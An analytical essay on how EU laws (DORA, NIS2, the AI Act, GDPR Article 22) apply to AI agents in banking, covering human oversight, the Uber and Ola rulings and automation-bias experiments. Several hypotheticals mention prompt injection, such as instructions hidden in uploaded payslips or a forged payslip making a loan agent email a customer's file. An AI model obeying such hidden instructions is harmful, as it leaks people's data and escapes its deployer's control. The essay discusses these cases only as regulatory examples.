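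DORA replaces these duties for banks because Article 4 of NIS2 lets sector-specific EU laws apply instead if their requirements are at least equivalent. Under its own terms, DORA is such a law for financial entities. Without this exception, a bank would need two risk frameworks for the same servers and would answer to two sets of authorities about them. The exception does not cover the bank's suppliers, so a cloud company remains subject to NIS2 even if the financial authorities also supervise it under DORA.

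### What supervisors have told banks about AI

BaFin, the German financial supervisor, published guidance on AI and ICT risk on 18 December 2025. The guidance is not mandatory, as BABL AI's *BaFin Issues AI ICT Risk Guidance* (2026) notes. According to Jones Day's *BaFin's Expectations for ICT Risk Management and the Use of AI* (2026), banks should fully embed AI systems, particularly large language models, in their existing ICT governance, testing and supplier management. The consultancy Baker Tilly illustrates the guidance with AI-supported lending in *ICT risks when using AI* and concludes that AI is now a concrete ICT asset subject to DORA. The guidance strongly supports treating the loan agent like any other system under DORA, though it comes from one national supervisor.

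The European Central Bank has since turned its attention to how banks shut down AI systems. *US and European regulators question banks about AI agents and cyber risks* (Constantin, 2026) cites a Reuters report that euro area banks have to map where they use AI, including through suppliers, so that they can switch systems off and restart them safely. This in effect applies DORA's inventory and continuity duties to AI. American supervisors have asked more direct questions about agents, such as what limits banks place on them and whether humans still make the key decisions.

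These questions may only be starting to arise in practice. The Brussels Times' *Europe's banks bet on AI, but regulators warn of mounting risks* (2026) reports that nearly nine in ten significant euro area banks use generative AI. Christine Lagarde, the ECB's president, thought most uses still involved limited autonomy, but agents were starting to take on more discretion in areas such as trading strategies.

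### Halting trades and authenticating payments

Trading already has rules that directly restrict the software. Under the EU's securities markets directive, MiFID II, and its technical standards, a firm that uses algorithmic trading must be able to cancel all its outstanding orders immediately. It must also have automatic controls that block orders above set values or too far from the market price. Trading venues must be able to halt trading when prices move sharply. The rules apply when software determines details of an order, such as its timing or price, with little or no human intervention, so they would cover an agent that does this. They don't require a person to approve each trade, and cancelling outstanding orders cannot undo completed trades.

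Payment law comes closer to requiring approval. When a customer makes an electronic payment, the bank must normally apply strong customer authentication, which requires at least two of something the customer knows (such as a password), something they have (such as a phone) and something they are (such as a fingerprint). For online payments, the authentication must be tied to the exact amount and recipient. A shopping agent can fill a basket, but the customer usually has to confirm the payment on their phone.

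Exceptions include many online payments of up to €30 and payments to recipients on the customer's trusted list. Companies can also skip this step when they use dedicated payment processes that the supervisor accepts as equally secure. The shopping agent may therefore face a stricter limit than a corporate agent that pays much larger invoices, because the company has to limit the corporate agent through permissions it sets itself.

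### Secure, resilient and unfair

A serious objection to this view is that these laws protect systems and services, and an agent can treat people unfairly without disrupting either. EUR-Lex's *Digital operational resilience for the financial sector*, an official summary, describes DORA's aim as enabling financial firms to "withstand, respond to and recover from" ICT disruptions and threats. Suppose the loan agent rejects people with foreign surnames more often than others with the same income and debts. If it reads only the files it is allowed to read, resists every attack in the annual test and never breaks down, the bank could meet all its duties under DORA while the agent treats thousands of people unfairly. DORA doesn't help the applicant with the namesake's debts either, because the agent had permission to search the records and send the letter. The bank may have to report such an error,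 but DORA gives the applicant no right to contest the decision.

Neither law generally requires a human to approve an agent's actions. Least privilege ties an agent's access to approved functions, and the bank decides which functions to approve. If the bank wants an agent to pay invoices of any size, it can give the agent a credential with no upper limit, provided it can justify the risk to its supervisor. The agent cannot exceed the €5,000 limit, but the bank can raise it. Article 22 of the GDPR, by contrast, restricts what the bank itself may do.

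Even DORA's rule on independent approval of changes does not expressly require a person to give the approval. A bank could try having a second agent approve software changes proposed by the first. If both ran on the same model, one hidden instruction might compromise both, and a supervisor would have good reason to doubt their independence. Under the wording of the technical standard, the supervisor would find it harder to object to two agents built on different models, with separate accounts and separate owners inside the bank.

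## The view that the overlap itself is the problem

By December 2027, a bank that builds its own loan agent will have described it in DORA's inventory, a data protection impact assessment and the AI Act's technical documentation, often in much the same words. Many companies think this repetition and the risk that duties conflict are the main fault in how Europe regulates AI, and they worry less about harms that no law covers.

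A study for the European Parliament's industry committee, published on 30 October 2025 according to Agence Europe's *AI Act, GDPR, DMA*, supports this view. MediaLaws' *Two pillars, one ecosystem* explains that the study examined whether the AI Act and other digital laws together produce uncertainty, duplicate duties or uneven burdens, and it concluded that they do. Morgan Lewis' *EU Parliament Publishes Report on Interaction Between EU Digital Regulations* (2025) summarises the finding that duties justified individually become duplicative in combination. The study also found that overlaps discourage companies from using AI, delay products and burden small firms and start-ups most, according to Ashurst's *What's up with AI and the EU Digital Framework?*. It recommended "light-touch" amendments and mutual recognition of impact assessments, so that an assessment under one law would count under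 another.

The study is about AI in general, but its argument applies more strongly to agents. Nannini and colleagues examine the AI Act alongside eight other EU laws that an agent can trigger. A company can work out once which laws apply to a conventional scoring program. But an agent that is connected to email or a new database may come under another law, and its owner may have to revise earlier assessments.

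The Commission gave similar reasons for the Digital Omnibus. Its *Commission Staff Working Document* (2025) notes that the accumulation of rules has sometimes harmed competitiveness, and that every group consulted was concerned about how the AI Act interacts with other laws. Companies and business associations often asked for more mutual recognition. The Commission left the cumulative effect of its digital rules to a later review, the Digital Fitness Check.

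### What the promised savings consist of

The Commission estimated that the two Omnibus bills would save businesses up to €1.34 billion a year. Its total of €5.05 billion by 2029 includes three years of these savings and about €1.04 billion in one-off savings. The table shows the four largest items and the single reporting point for cyber incidents.

| Measure | Estimated saving for businesses | Basis |
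|---|---|---|
| Lighter rules for custom-made cloud services | €1.016 billion, once | Companies avoid renegotiating contracts |
| Fewer cookie banners | €820 million a year | About half of European websites would no longer need them |
| No duty on companies to ensure AI literacy | €222.75 million a year | 222,750 companies that use AI, at €1,000 each |
| High-risk duties postponed until standards are ready | €68–204 million a year | Costs would be about 34 percent higher without standards, according to a survey with 44 responses |
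| Single reporting point | €41.5 million a year | Half the cost of 188,800 reports at €440 each |

Cookie banners account for about 61 percent of the annual total and have little to do with agents. The items on AI literacy and high-risk systems lighten or delay duties without removing any duplication. Only the reporting point would spare companies work they now repeat under DORA, NIS2 and the GDPR, and it accounts for about 3 percent of the total. That figure assumes that companies report every incident. If they filed only the 1,340 reports recorded in 2024, the saving would be €294,800 a year.

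The European Commission's summary of savings has no entry for combining impact assessments. The Commission also had no reliable figures for what the AI Act costs businesses, because most of the Act did not yet apply. Its older estimate was at most around €10,000 for a company with a high-risk system, plus €3,000 to €7,500 for verification in some cases. The estimated saving on AI literacy is probably too high, since the adopted law kept a weaker duty on companies. The European Commission's *Simpler digital rules to help EU businesses grow* (2025) also mentions €150 billion a year from European Business Wallets, but these digital tools for identifying companies and exchanging documents are a separate proposal.

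Companies complained more about missing guidance than about duplication. In the Commission's consultation, AI developers most often named the lack of standards, guidance and other tools as their main obstacle (62 replies), followed by uncertainty about which rules applied to them (52). In a separate panel of small and medium-sized firms, 30 percent reported such uncertainty and only 8 percent mentioned bureaucratic hurdles or duplication. Overlapping laws may cause some of the uncertainty, but companies still seem more troubled by unclear requirements than by duplicate ones.

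### Impossible, repetitive or already reconciled

When companies say that two laws conflict, they may mean that nobody could obey both, that they have to do the same work twice, or that two duties seem incompatible until one finds the clause that reconciles them. Only the first would leave a company with no lawful way to run its agent.

The AI Act's drafters anticipated one case where complying with both the Act and the GDPR would be nearly impossible. Providers must check a high-risk system's data for bias. To find out whether a loan agent disadvantages an ethnic minority, a provider may need to know which applicants belong to that minority, but the GDPR generally prohibits the use of such data. The Act therefore lets providers use sensitive data to detect and correct bias, under strict conditions. The 2026 amendments put this permission in a new Article 4a.

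Five other alleged conflicts are less severe, though urgent security fixes come close to a real clash.

### Keeping logs and erasing data

The AI Act requires providers and deployers of high-risk systems to keep the logs under their control for at least six months. The GDPR lets a company keep personal data only as long as it needs the data, and gives people a right to have their data erased. Suppose the loan agent rejects someone in March 2028, and in April the applicant asks the bank to delete everything it holds on them. The log shows which credit records the agent opened.

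The bank may keep the log because, under Article 17(3) of the GDPR, the right to erasure does not apply where the law requires a company to process the data. Article 19 of the AI Act, in the text that Osborne Clarke reproduces, makes the six-month retention period subject to other laws, "in particular" those on data protection. Although each law makes an exception for the other, the six months still apply because the GDPR sets no shorter period. By October, the bank needs another reason to keep the log, such as defending itself against a discrimination claim.

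The legal obligation exempts from erasure only what the AI Act requires the bank to log. Article 12 covers events that help to identify risks and monitor the system, but an agent's log may by default contain everything the agent read, including three months of the applicant's bank statements. The bank could more easily justify a log that records which document the agent opened without copying its contents. Notes in the agent's memory are not automatically logs, so the bank may have to erase them. The logging duty does not bind the bank until December 2027, so if it refuses an erasure request today, it has to rely on something else, such as DORA's logging rules.

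### Stopping the agent and keeping the service running

The AI Act's stop button might seem to clash with DORA's duty to keep critical or important functions, such as consumer lending, running.

However, DORA protects lending as a service and does not require any particular program to keep running. If officers or an older scoring system take over, the bank complies with both laws. Article 15 of the AI Act also provides for this, as it mentions backup and fail-safe plans as ways to make a system robust.

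The two duties are harder to reconcile where stopping is dangerous. An agent that helps to balance an electricity grid is likely to be high-risk under the AI Act, and the grid operator comes under NIS2. Article 14 requires the agent to stop in a "safe state". Because a sudden halt could cause a blackout, this might mean holding the last settings until an engineer takes control.

### Security fixes and a new conformity assessment

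Suppose a telecoms company uses an agent to decide who can get a phone contract on credit, and a researcher finds that the agent follows instructions hidden in uploaded payslips. NIS2 requires the company to deal with vulnerabilities in its systems. But if the fix is a substantial modification under the AI Act, the provider must repeat the conformity assessment before the new version goes into service.

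Most fixes should not count as substantial modifications. Narrowing the agent's permissions or filtering uploads leaves its purpose unchanged and improves the security that Article 15 requires. However, Article 3(23) refers to changes by which compliance "is affected" and does not specify whether this includes improvements. The Cyber Resilience Act is clearer: under one of its recitals, security updates that reduce risk without changing a product's purpose are not substantial modifications. The Commission has promised guidelines on substantial modification under the AI Act, which could take the same position.

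Replacing the model is more difficult because a new model might resist the attack but also approve different customers. The provider can avoid a new assessment if its first one describes how it will replace models and which tests a new model must pass. If an attack forces an unplanned replacement, the company can switch off document uploads or have employees decide applications until the provider has reassessed the agent. This interrupts the service but lets the company obey both laws.

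The grace period for agents already in use before December 2027 may create the worst incentive. A significant design change would end an agent's exemption, so its owner has a reason to put off replacing a vulnerable model, even though NIS2 requires the owner to deal with the vulnerability.

### Three assessments of one agent

Impact assessments are the clearest example of repetition. Once the AI Act's high-risk duties apply, its fundamental-rights assessment is due before first use. Article 27, as reproduced by the data protection consultancy DATUREX, requires this assessment from public bodies, private companies that provide public services, and deployers that use high-risk AI for credit scoring or for life and health insurance. The bank therefore has to carry out all three assessments in the table.

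| | GDPR impact assessment | AI Act fundamental-rights assessment | DORA risk assessment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main concern | People whose data the agent processes | People whose rights the agent's use may affect | The bank's systems and services |
| Typical finding | The agent reads more of the applicant's bank statements than it needs | The agent rejects people with foreign surnames more often | An outage at the model's developer would halt lending |
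| When | Before processing starts | Before first use | At every major change |
| Who receives it | The data protection authority, if a high risk remains | The market surveillance authority | The financial supervisor, on request |

CADE Project's *EU AI Act faces complexity test* gives the example of public bodies that will have to assess the same AI system under both the GDPR and the AI Act. The Parliament study called for joint templates, or guidance that would let companies reuse parts of one assessment in the other.

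Alessandro Mantelero, a law professor at the Politecnico di Torino, objects that this is overlap, not duplication. The two assessments coincide only if the system processes personal data and the deployer is also the controller. Even then, under Article 27(4), the AI Act's assessment "shall complement" the GDPR one, so the bank need not repeat what it has already covered. Taylor Wessing's *The EU AI Act and the GDPR* notes that another clause requires deployers, where applicable, to use the provider's instructions in their GDPR assessment. Mantelero also points out that members of a law firm that advises technology companies co-wrote the study, and asks how to prevent conflicts of interest.

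Mantelero seems right about the law, but the study has a point about practice. All three assessments start with a description of the agent, its data and the people who can intervene. In a large bank, separate teams are likely to write these descriptions on separate forms. If the agent gains access to a second credit agency, all three teams may have to revise them. A joint template could remove most of this duplicate work without changing any law. Mantelero supports the idea and has been developing one with the Catalan data protection authority.

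The problem also affects fewer agents than commentators suggest. A private company that uses a recruitment agent normally needs a GDPR assessment, but it needs the assessment under Article 27 of the AI Act only if it provides public services. A coding agent may require neither assessment.

### What the AI Act spares banks

The AI Act has several clauses to keep financial institutions from doing the same work twice. If the bank is the agent's provider, Article 17(4) treats it as meeting most of the quality management requirements when it complies with the governance rules in financial law. This exception does not cover risk management, monitoring after launch or incident reporting. But Article 9(10) lets providers combine the AI Act's risk management with procedures that other EU laws already require. The bank may also keep its logs and technical documentation with its other regulatory records.

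In November 2025, the European Banking Authority compared the AI Act with EU banking and payments law and found no significant contradictions. The authority helps to write the detailed banking rules and would be well placed to notice a clash, so its finding is strong evidence that banks do not face impossible demands. Hogan Lovells' *AI regulation in financial services* cautions that the two frameworks may still not fit together seamlessly. A bank has to work out which of its existing procedures satisfy which article of the AI Act, and it tends to make conservative assumptions because it is uncertain what counts as an AI system.

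These shortcuts are for financial institutions. A software company that sells the same loan agent to ten banks needs its own quality management system under the AI Act. The shortcuts therefore favour banks that build their own agents, often the largest ones, while the study's main concern was start-ups.

### Several authorities and one event

If an applicant's forged payslip makes the loan agent email another customer's file to a stranger, the data protection authority can investigate the leak, and the financial supervisor can examine the bank's access controls under DORA. From December 2027, someone may also have to check whether the agent met the AI Act's security requirements. If the cloud company was at fault, its NIS2 authority may also get involved.

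The European Commission surveyed companies that had pledged to follow parts of the AI Act early, and about 57 percent of respondents expected fragmented supervision to cause difficulties. Many of the first member states to set up their supervision had divided it among several authorities.

Several provisions limit the repetition. Under Article 74 of the AI Act, the same financial supervisor can normally examine the bank's agent under both that law and DORA. In several countries, according to Mantelero, data protection authorities also supervise compliance with parts of the AI Act. Under Article 35 of NIS2, a company fined under the GDPR cannot be fined again under NIS2 for the same conduct. The AI Act requires authorities to take into account fines under other laws for the same act or omission.

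None of this gives one authority the final word on the whole event. The data protection authority might order the bank to stop using the agent while the financial supervisor mainly wants lending to continue. The bank can satisfy both if it has a fallback, but it may still have to explain the same email to two sets of investigators, who want different documents on different dates. In *Meta Platforms v Bundeskartellamt* (2023), the Court of Justice held that a competition authority examining compliance with the GDPR must cooperate sincerely with the data protection authorities and may not depart from their decisions. The same duty would probably apply to authorities that investigate an agent, but their investigations would remain separate.

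### Simplification and its critics

Critics of the Omnibus reply that it removes protections along with the paperwork. The Jacques Delors Centre's *The EU's Digital Omnibus is heading in the wrong direction* (2026) argues that the Commission presented substantive changes as technical ones and did not fully assess their effects. This could weaken fundamental rights and make the changes vulnerable in court. The think tank also calls the savings estimates "overly simplistic and one-sided".

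This complaint applies to the Commission's estimate that postponing the high-risk duties would avoid up to €204 million a year in costs. The Commission's summary of savings leaves out the harm to people whom an agent wrongly rejects during the extra sixteen months without mandatory oversight. That harm is hard to price, and omitting it makes almost any postponement look worthwhile.

A study for Parliament's own internal market committee, published on 24 February 2026, supports the critics. Agence Europe's *Independent study by European Parliament confirms accusations of "deregulation" of digital simplification package* reports that the study found the Commission's changes tend to weaken standards for data protection and the supervision of AI. This does not necessarily contradict the earlier study for the industry committee. Parliament could recognise under one law an impact assessment done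 under another, as that earlier study recommends, and still reject amendments that weaken people's rights.

NGOs and trade unions had warned the Commission against lowering the AI Act's level of protection before it proposed the Omnibus. At a meeting on the GDPR in July 2025, civil society organisations strongly opposed any amendment. Businesses there were divided. Some wanted targeted changes but also warned that reopening the whole law could create uncertainty after they had invested in compliance. Consumer associations similarly argued that delaying the AI Act would discourage companies from investing in compliance.

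The critics' case is weaker against changes that only merge paperwork. If the loan agent confuses an applicant with someone of the same name, the applicant loses nothing when the bank writes one combined assessment instead of two, as long as it still examines the same risks. But the applicant could be much worse off if the bank no longer had to consider involving an officer before the rejection, as under the Commission's original amendment to Article 22, or if it could more easily refuse to disclose the data behind the decision. The Commission put both of these changes in the same bill as the single reporting point, so Parliament and the governments have to separate them clause by clause.

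## Whether a human overseer takes a decision outside the GDPR rule

A bank may hope to satisfy two laws by having an officer sign off the loan agent's decisions. The officer would be the human overseer that Article 14 of the AI Act requires, and because a person took part, the decisions would no longer be solely automated under Article 22 of the GDPR. The European Data Protection Board and the European Data Protection Supervisor gave this view some support in their 2021 joint opinion on the draft AI Act, where they wrote that qualified human oversight could ensure respect for Article 22.

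Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, argue that a decision can still be automated under the GDPR even if the provider and the bank meet their oversight duties under the AI Act and the officer fully understands automation bias. They rely on *SCHUFA*, in which the Court of Justice looked at the whole process of granting a loan and not just at who formally made the final decision. The AI Act's duties concern how the provider designs the system and how the deployer staffs it, so complying with them does not show how a particular application was decided.

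| | Article 14 of the AI Act | Article 22 of the GDPR |
|---|---|---|
| What matters | Whether people can effectively supervise the system | Whether a person took a meaningful part in this decision |
| Who must comply | The provider, with related duties for the deployer | The controller |
| Technology covered | High-risk AI systems | Any automated processing of personal data, even a simple script |
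| Start date for the loan agent | 2 December 2027 | 25 May 2018 |
| Result of passing the test | The bank may use the agent if it meets the other requirements | Article 22 does not apply to the decision |

Suppose the officer is properly trained and has a screen that shows every record the agent opened and a button that stops the agent, but approves forty rejections without opening a single file. The system may still comply with Article 14, because the officer was able to supervise it. The rejections are nevertheless solely automated decisions, because nobody considered them. Conversely, Article 22 does not apply if an officer carefully decides every case after speaking to the applicant, but a provider that built the agent with no safe way to stop it still breaches Article 14.

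Laux and Ruschemeier's reading of Article 14 brings the two tests closer together. They argue that because oversight has to be effective, a provider cannot comply just by telling officers that automation bias exists. If officers routinely follow wrong recommendations, that could be evidence of a breach of the AI Act too. But even a good record across thousands of cases would not prove that anyone had considered a particular applicant.

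### What the applicant gains or loses

If the officer's involvement was meaningful, the applicant loses the right to a human review and the other safeguards of Article 22. The applicant also loses the right to the explanation that the Court of Justice described in *Dun & Bradstreet*, because the GDPR guarantees it only for automated decisions. The applicant keeps the rights to see the data, have errors corrected and complain to an authority.

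A mediocre human review can therefore leave a loan applicant with fewer rights than no review. If the agent alone rejects the applicant it confused with a namesake, and the bank relies on the contract exception, the applicant can insist that an officer look at the file and listen to them. The applicant has no such right under Article 22 if an officer spent five minutes genuinely reviewing the file before the rejection but missed the mistake. This gives the bank a reason to pay for just enough review to keep its decisions outside Article 22.

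The revised Consumer Credit Directive reduces this problem for consumer loans. It gives consumers a right to human intervention, an explanation and a review whenever the creditworthiness assessment involves automated processing, even if a person also took part. It gives no such rights to job applicants whom a recruitment agent ranks too low. National rules implementing the directive were due to apply from 20 November 2026.

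If the officers' involvement was only nominal, the Article 22 safeguards apply and the bank may be in breach. Because it believed Article 22 didn't apply, it may have no exception to rely on, and may not have told applicants about the automated decision or offered them a review. Laux and Ruschemeier consider it almost impossible for an outsider to prove that a human actually made a decision. However, the GDPR requires controllers to be able to demonstrate that they comply, so poor records are mainly a problem for the bank.

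### The right to an explanation under Article 86

Article 86 of the AI Act fills part of the gap because it applies whether or not a person was involved in the decision. It gives the affected person a right to a clear explanation from the deployer of the AI system's role and the main elements of the decision. The right covers decisions that a deployer bases on the output of a high-risk system listed in Annex III, except for critical infrastructure systems. The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects that the person considers harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights.

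An applicant could learn, for example, that the agent recommended refusal because of existing debts and that the officer agreed. But Article 86 does not entitle them to have the application reconsidered. It also does not apply where other EU law already provides the same right, so for solely automated decisions the explanation normally comes from the GDPR, as part of a stronger set of rights. According to Hogan Lovells' *Dutch DPA draft guidelines on the right to explanation in ADM*, the Dutch data protection authority considers that the explanation should enable people to check their data, ask for human intervention and challenge the decision.

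The start date of Article 86 is open to argument. The article is outside the chapter containing the postponed high-risk duties, in the chapter on enforcement and remedies, and most of the Act has applied since 2 August 2026. An applicant rejected by a bank's agent this autumn could therefore try to rely on it. The bank would answer that the right exists only for high-risk systems, and that its agent cannot legally be one until the high-risk rules apply on 2 December 2027. The bank's reading seems better, so applicants should not count on Article 86 before then. Agents that benefit from the grace period may remain outside the article for longer.

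### What makes involvement meaningful

In their guidelines on Article 22, the data protection authorities warn that a controller "cannot avoid the Article 22 provisions by fabricating human involvement". Reviewers must have the power and skill to change the decision, and they must consider all the relevant data.

Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens' *Meaningful Human Intervention* (2025), a consultation draft by the Dutch data protection authority, gives examples of reviewers contributing something that the software lacked or could not interpret. An algorithm flags a warehouse employee as an underperformer for clocking in late, but a reviewer sees that the employee had a dentist appointment. Another algorithm treats an unusually large amount as a sign of fraud, but a reviewer notices a misplaced comma in the figure. If reviewers have no room to contribute in this way, the authority says, the decision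 may still count as solely automated.

Reviewers can have enough time and skill but still lack real authority. In another of the draft's examples, an intermediary that assesses insurance claims tells its reviewers not to decide in the policyholder's favour too often. A numerical score can also undermine a reviewer's confidence. A recruiter may be convinced after an interview that a candidate lacks leadership qualities, then doubt it because an algorithm gave the candidate's cover letter a 9.

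The Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens published its final guidance in July 2025. In its press release, *Better decision-making with AI* (2025), it warned that time pressure or an unclear system can affect the decision. The GDPR itself sets no minimum review time per case and no minimum share of decisions that reviewers must change.

Agents make meaningful review harder because they can gather their own information. A conventional scoring program normally works from a file that someone else has put together, but the loan agent compiles its own, so the officer has to review the agent's searches as well as its conclusion.

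### The Uber and Ola rulings

On 4 April 2023, the Amsterdam Court of Appeal decided several cases that drivers had brought against the ride-hailing companies Uber and Ola. In one, Uber had permanently closed four drivers' accounts for alleged fraud. According to BDK Advokati's *Uber judgment*, Uber argued that its software used dozens of rules to detect possible fraud, and that two members of a risk team then made the decision. Uber said its internal protocols required them to analyse other facts besides the software's findings.

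On paper, this looks like meaningful involvement, and the lower court had accepted that it was. De Clercq's *Amsterdam District Court rules on automated decision making Uber* explains that the court relied on Uber's statement that two employees had to agree before the company closed an account.

The appeal court held that Uber had decided three of the drivers' cases solely by automated means and had breached Article 22. Uber did not explain how its employees had influenced these decisions, and the court saw no sign that anyone had contacted the drivers or let them give their side. WageIndicator's *April 2023* summary of the case says Uber had not shown that the work of its risk team in Kraków was much more than a "purely symbolic act". The court also had no examples or figures for cases in which a conversation with a driver had determined whether a temporary block became permanent.

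The fourth driver lost on this point because Uber had held a personal interview before closing the account, which made real human involvement plausible. Uber described the same process for all four drivers, so the ruling shows how much the application of Article 22 depends on the individual decision. It does not establish that a company must always interview the person. A detailed note of what the reviewer checked might have been enough, but Uber apparently could not produce one.

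Uber was also wrong to refuse the three drivers information about the automated decisions. In October 2023, the court ordered it to pay €584,000 in penalties for not complying with the April ruling (Eurofound, *Amsterdam Court of Appeal rules Uber violated data protection rights*, 2023).

The Ola case concerned less visible decisions. According to WageIndicator's *April 2023* entry on Ola, the drivers' requests included information on a "fraud probability score", an "earning profile" and the allocation of rides. One legal question was whether such processing affected drivers significantly enough to fall under Article 22. The court treated ride allocation and fraud scores as automated decisions, months before the Court of Justice reached a similar conclusion about credit scores in *SCHUFA*. A score that a bank's agent uses internally may therefore also fall under Article 22.

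These are rulings by one national court, and courts elsewhere may ask for less evidence. The Dutch data protection authority has since taken a strict line too, fining Uber €824,990,000 in August 2026. The French authority, CNIL, had received the original complaint on behalf of more than 170 drivers. Its notice, *Automated decisions* (2026), reports that the Dutch authority found a "complete absence of human intervention" when Uber deactivated accounts over suspected fraud or low customer ratings. Even temporary deactivations counted, because a driver with a blocked account cannot earn money. A bank could face the same argument if its agent puts an urgent loan application on hold.

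Uber disputes the findings. According to The Next Web's *Uber is fined 825 million euros over automated driver suspensions*, the company said that suspensions were usually brief and that it had never automated a permanent deactivation. Sterling reported in *Dutch regulator fines Uber $966 million for automating driver suspensions* that Uber would appeal against the fine, the second-largest under the GDPR.

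The EU has also adopted a stricter rule for platforms such as Uber. Under the Platform Work Directive, which member states had to transpose by 2 December 2026, a human must take any decision to restrict, suspend or terminate a worker's account.

### An invented example: 600 applications a day

Suppose a bank's credit agent decides 600 applications a day, and two reviewers check every decision. If each works seven hours without a break, together they have 84 seconds per application. If the agent gets 5 percent of its decisions wrong, it makes 30 errors a day. If the reviewers catch a fifth of those errors, they correct six and miss 24.

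Under the AI Act, from December 2027, the bank could point out that its reviewers are trained, have a clear screen, and can overrule the agent or stop it with a button. A supervisor might accept these measures as formally sufficient, but the 24 errors would give it good reason to doubt that the oversight was effective.

The bank's position under Article 22 is worse. In 84 seconds, a reviewer can read the agent's summary but can hardly open the credit record, compare the spelling of names and telephone the applicant. A person was clearly involved in the six corrected decisions but probably not in any meaningful sense in many of the others, and the bank cannot predict which applications will get real attention. The bank would be wise to treat all 600 decisions as solely automated and make sure an exception covers them.

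The low number of corrections does not prove this by itself. These reviewers change 1 percent of decisions, but perfect reviewers would change only 5 percent, or none if the agent were never wrong. The relevant measure is the share of the agent's errors that the reviewers catch, which the bank could estimate by having someone thoroughly recheck some of the files.

Now suppose the bank changes only which decisions the two reviewers check. Assume that the agent refuses 150 of the 600 applications, and that 15 of its 30 errors are wrongful refusals.

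| What the reviewers check | Time per case | Article 22 | Article 14 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 600 decisions | 84 seconds | Probably applies to many of them | Acceptable on paper, doubtful in effect |
| The 150 refusals | 5 minutes 36 seconds | May no longer apply to refusals; applies to approvals | Better for refusals, but someone must also monitor approvals |
| 15 refusals, if one refused applicant in ten asks for a review | 56 minutes | Applies to all 600 | Weak on its own, because nobody supervises the agent as it works |
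| A random sample of 30 decisions | 28 minutes | Applies to at least the other 570 | Useful if reviewers can correct the patterns they find |

If the reviewers check only refusals, they have four times as long for each one. If they now catch three fifths of the wrongful refusals, they correct nine, and 21 of the 30 errors remain. If they still catch only a fifth, they correct three and 27 remain, which is worse than before. Nobody checks the approvals, which Article 22 also covers because a loan contract has legal effects. Someone who gets a loan they cannot repay may be worse off than someone wrongly refused one.

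When a human reviews decisions only on request, the agent has already made the decision, so the review is a safeguard and does not take the decision outside Article 22. The few people who ask get a very careful review. But if wrongly refused applicants are no more likely to ask than others, only one or two of the 15 will do so on a given day.

Sampling helps individuals even less, since a random daily sample of 30 decisions contains one or two errors on average. But over 20 working days, the reviewers would examine 600 decisions in detail. They might find about 30 errors, notice that several involve namesakes and have the engineers fix the search, which could prevent more harm than checking letters at the end. Beduschi recommends this kind of system-level oversight. It fits Article 14 well, but a bank that relied on it would need an exception under Article 22 for nearly everything its agent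 decided.

### How often people correct machines

The catch rate of one fifth is made up. *The Impact of Human-AI Interaction on Discrimination* (Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, 2025) examines how real lenders and recruiters respond to AI advice. The researchers, most of them at the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, first had 528 people in Italy and Germany add up numbers for five minutes and play a game in which they could repay or keep borrowed money. The results were used to train models that predicted how well someone would work or repay. The "generic" models used gender and nationality and favoured men and Germans, while the "fair" models left out gender and nationality.

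The researchers then asked 1,411 human resources and banking professionals to choose one applicant from each of 12 pairs. Of these, 460 had no AI advice, 474 had advice from a fair model and 477 had advice from a generic one. Their pay depended partly on the performance of an applicant they had chosen.

*Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, the conference paper on the experiment by Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, reports that participants chose the applicant the AI preferred only about 55 percent of the time, even when its grades for the two applicants differed clearly. They followed the fair models no more often than the generic ones. Without AI, their choices favoured women. The fair models removed this gender gap, while the generic models led participants to discriminate against women and Italians.

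Gaudeul and colleagues conclude that the professionals showed aversion to the algorithm rather than automation bias. If people in a real bank departed from the AI's advice this often, there would be a good argument that their involvement was meaningful, and Article 22 might not apply. But the discriminatory models still influenced the outcome, so a decision can fall outside Article 22 because a person really took part in it and still be unfair.

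The researchers had also warned participants that relying on the generic model might lead them to discriminate, but the model still influenced them. This suggests that a law requiring providers to make overseers aware of automation bias may not be enough to prevent that bias.

Most participants would also have earned more by following the AI every time. The invented example left out the possibility that reviewers would wrongly change correct decisions. If the bank's reviewers did this to 1 percent of the agent's 570 correct decisions, they would introduce about six new errors a day, as many as they corrected.

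The experiment differs from a bank's approval queue. Participants chose between two people on the basis of six characteristics, and could not investigate a file or speak to anyone. A bank officer who can accept a rejection with one click, but must write a justification to overturn it, may follow the machine far more often than the participants did.

In another hiring experiment, people followed the AI more. In *When Bias Backfires* (Kuhl and Bush, 2025), 294 participants made 60 simulated decisions, some with advice from an AI biased towards men or women. When the candidates were similarly qualified, participants followed the advice about 70 percent of the time, and only eight participants noticed the bias. In later decisions without AI, those who had received no explanations continued to favour the same gender as the AI, while those who had been shown how a different candidate profile would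 have changed its advice leaned towards the other gender.

Showing that automation bias affected a particular applicant is harder. Laux and Ruschemeier point out that one decision rarely proves it, and suggest that experts examine the conditions of the review, including the time stamps. A log of 300 approvals, each ten seconds after the last, would be much stronger evidence than one bad rejection. People sometimes also disagree about what counts as an error. In one of their examples, a recruitment system selects three of ten women and four of ten men for interview. The women's rate is 75 percent of the men's, below the provider's own fairness standard of 80 percent, but the employer might still consider the selection fair.

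### Taking the blame or preventing the error

A pessimistic reading of this evidence is that the overseer is mainly there to take the blame. Ben Green argued in a 2022 article that people cannot perform the oversight that policies on government algorithms expect of them, and that these policies shift responsibility away from those who choose and build the systems.

The Parliament Magazine's *AI Act should mandate human oversight tests* cites a 2018 case in which a self-driving car killed Elaine Herzberg in the United States. The car had been driving itself for nearly 20 minutes and alerted its operator 0.2 seconds before the collision. The operator later pleaded guilty to endangerment, but prosecutors did not charge Uber, which was testing the car. The operator had been looking at a phone, and investigators thought an attentive driver could probably have avoided the crash, so the case is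 not a clear example of impossible oversight. But they also criticised Uber for doing too little about the complacency that develops when a machine usually works.

A manager might blame a bank reviewer who misses one of the 24 errors, but the bank remains legally responsible under both the GDPR and the AI Act. The applicant may lose more, because the reviewer's involvement can remove the safeguards of Article 22 without correcting the mistake.

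On the optimistic reading, oversight fails because organisations design it badly. The professionals Gaudeul and colleagues interviewed wanted clearer guidance on when to override the AI and feedback on whether their decisions had been right. The researchers recommend both, along with regular monitoring of outcomes. Laux and Ruschemeier write that workload, tiredness and screen design can contribute to automation bias. A bank or its supplier can change at least the workload and the screen.

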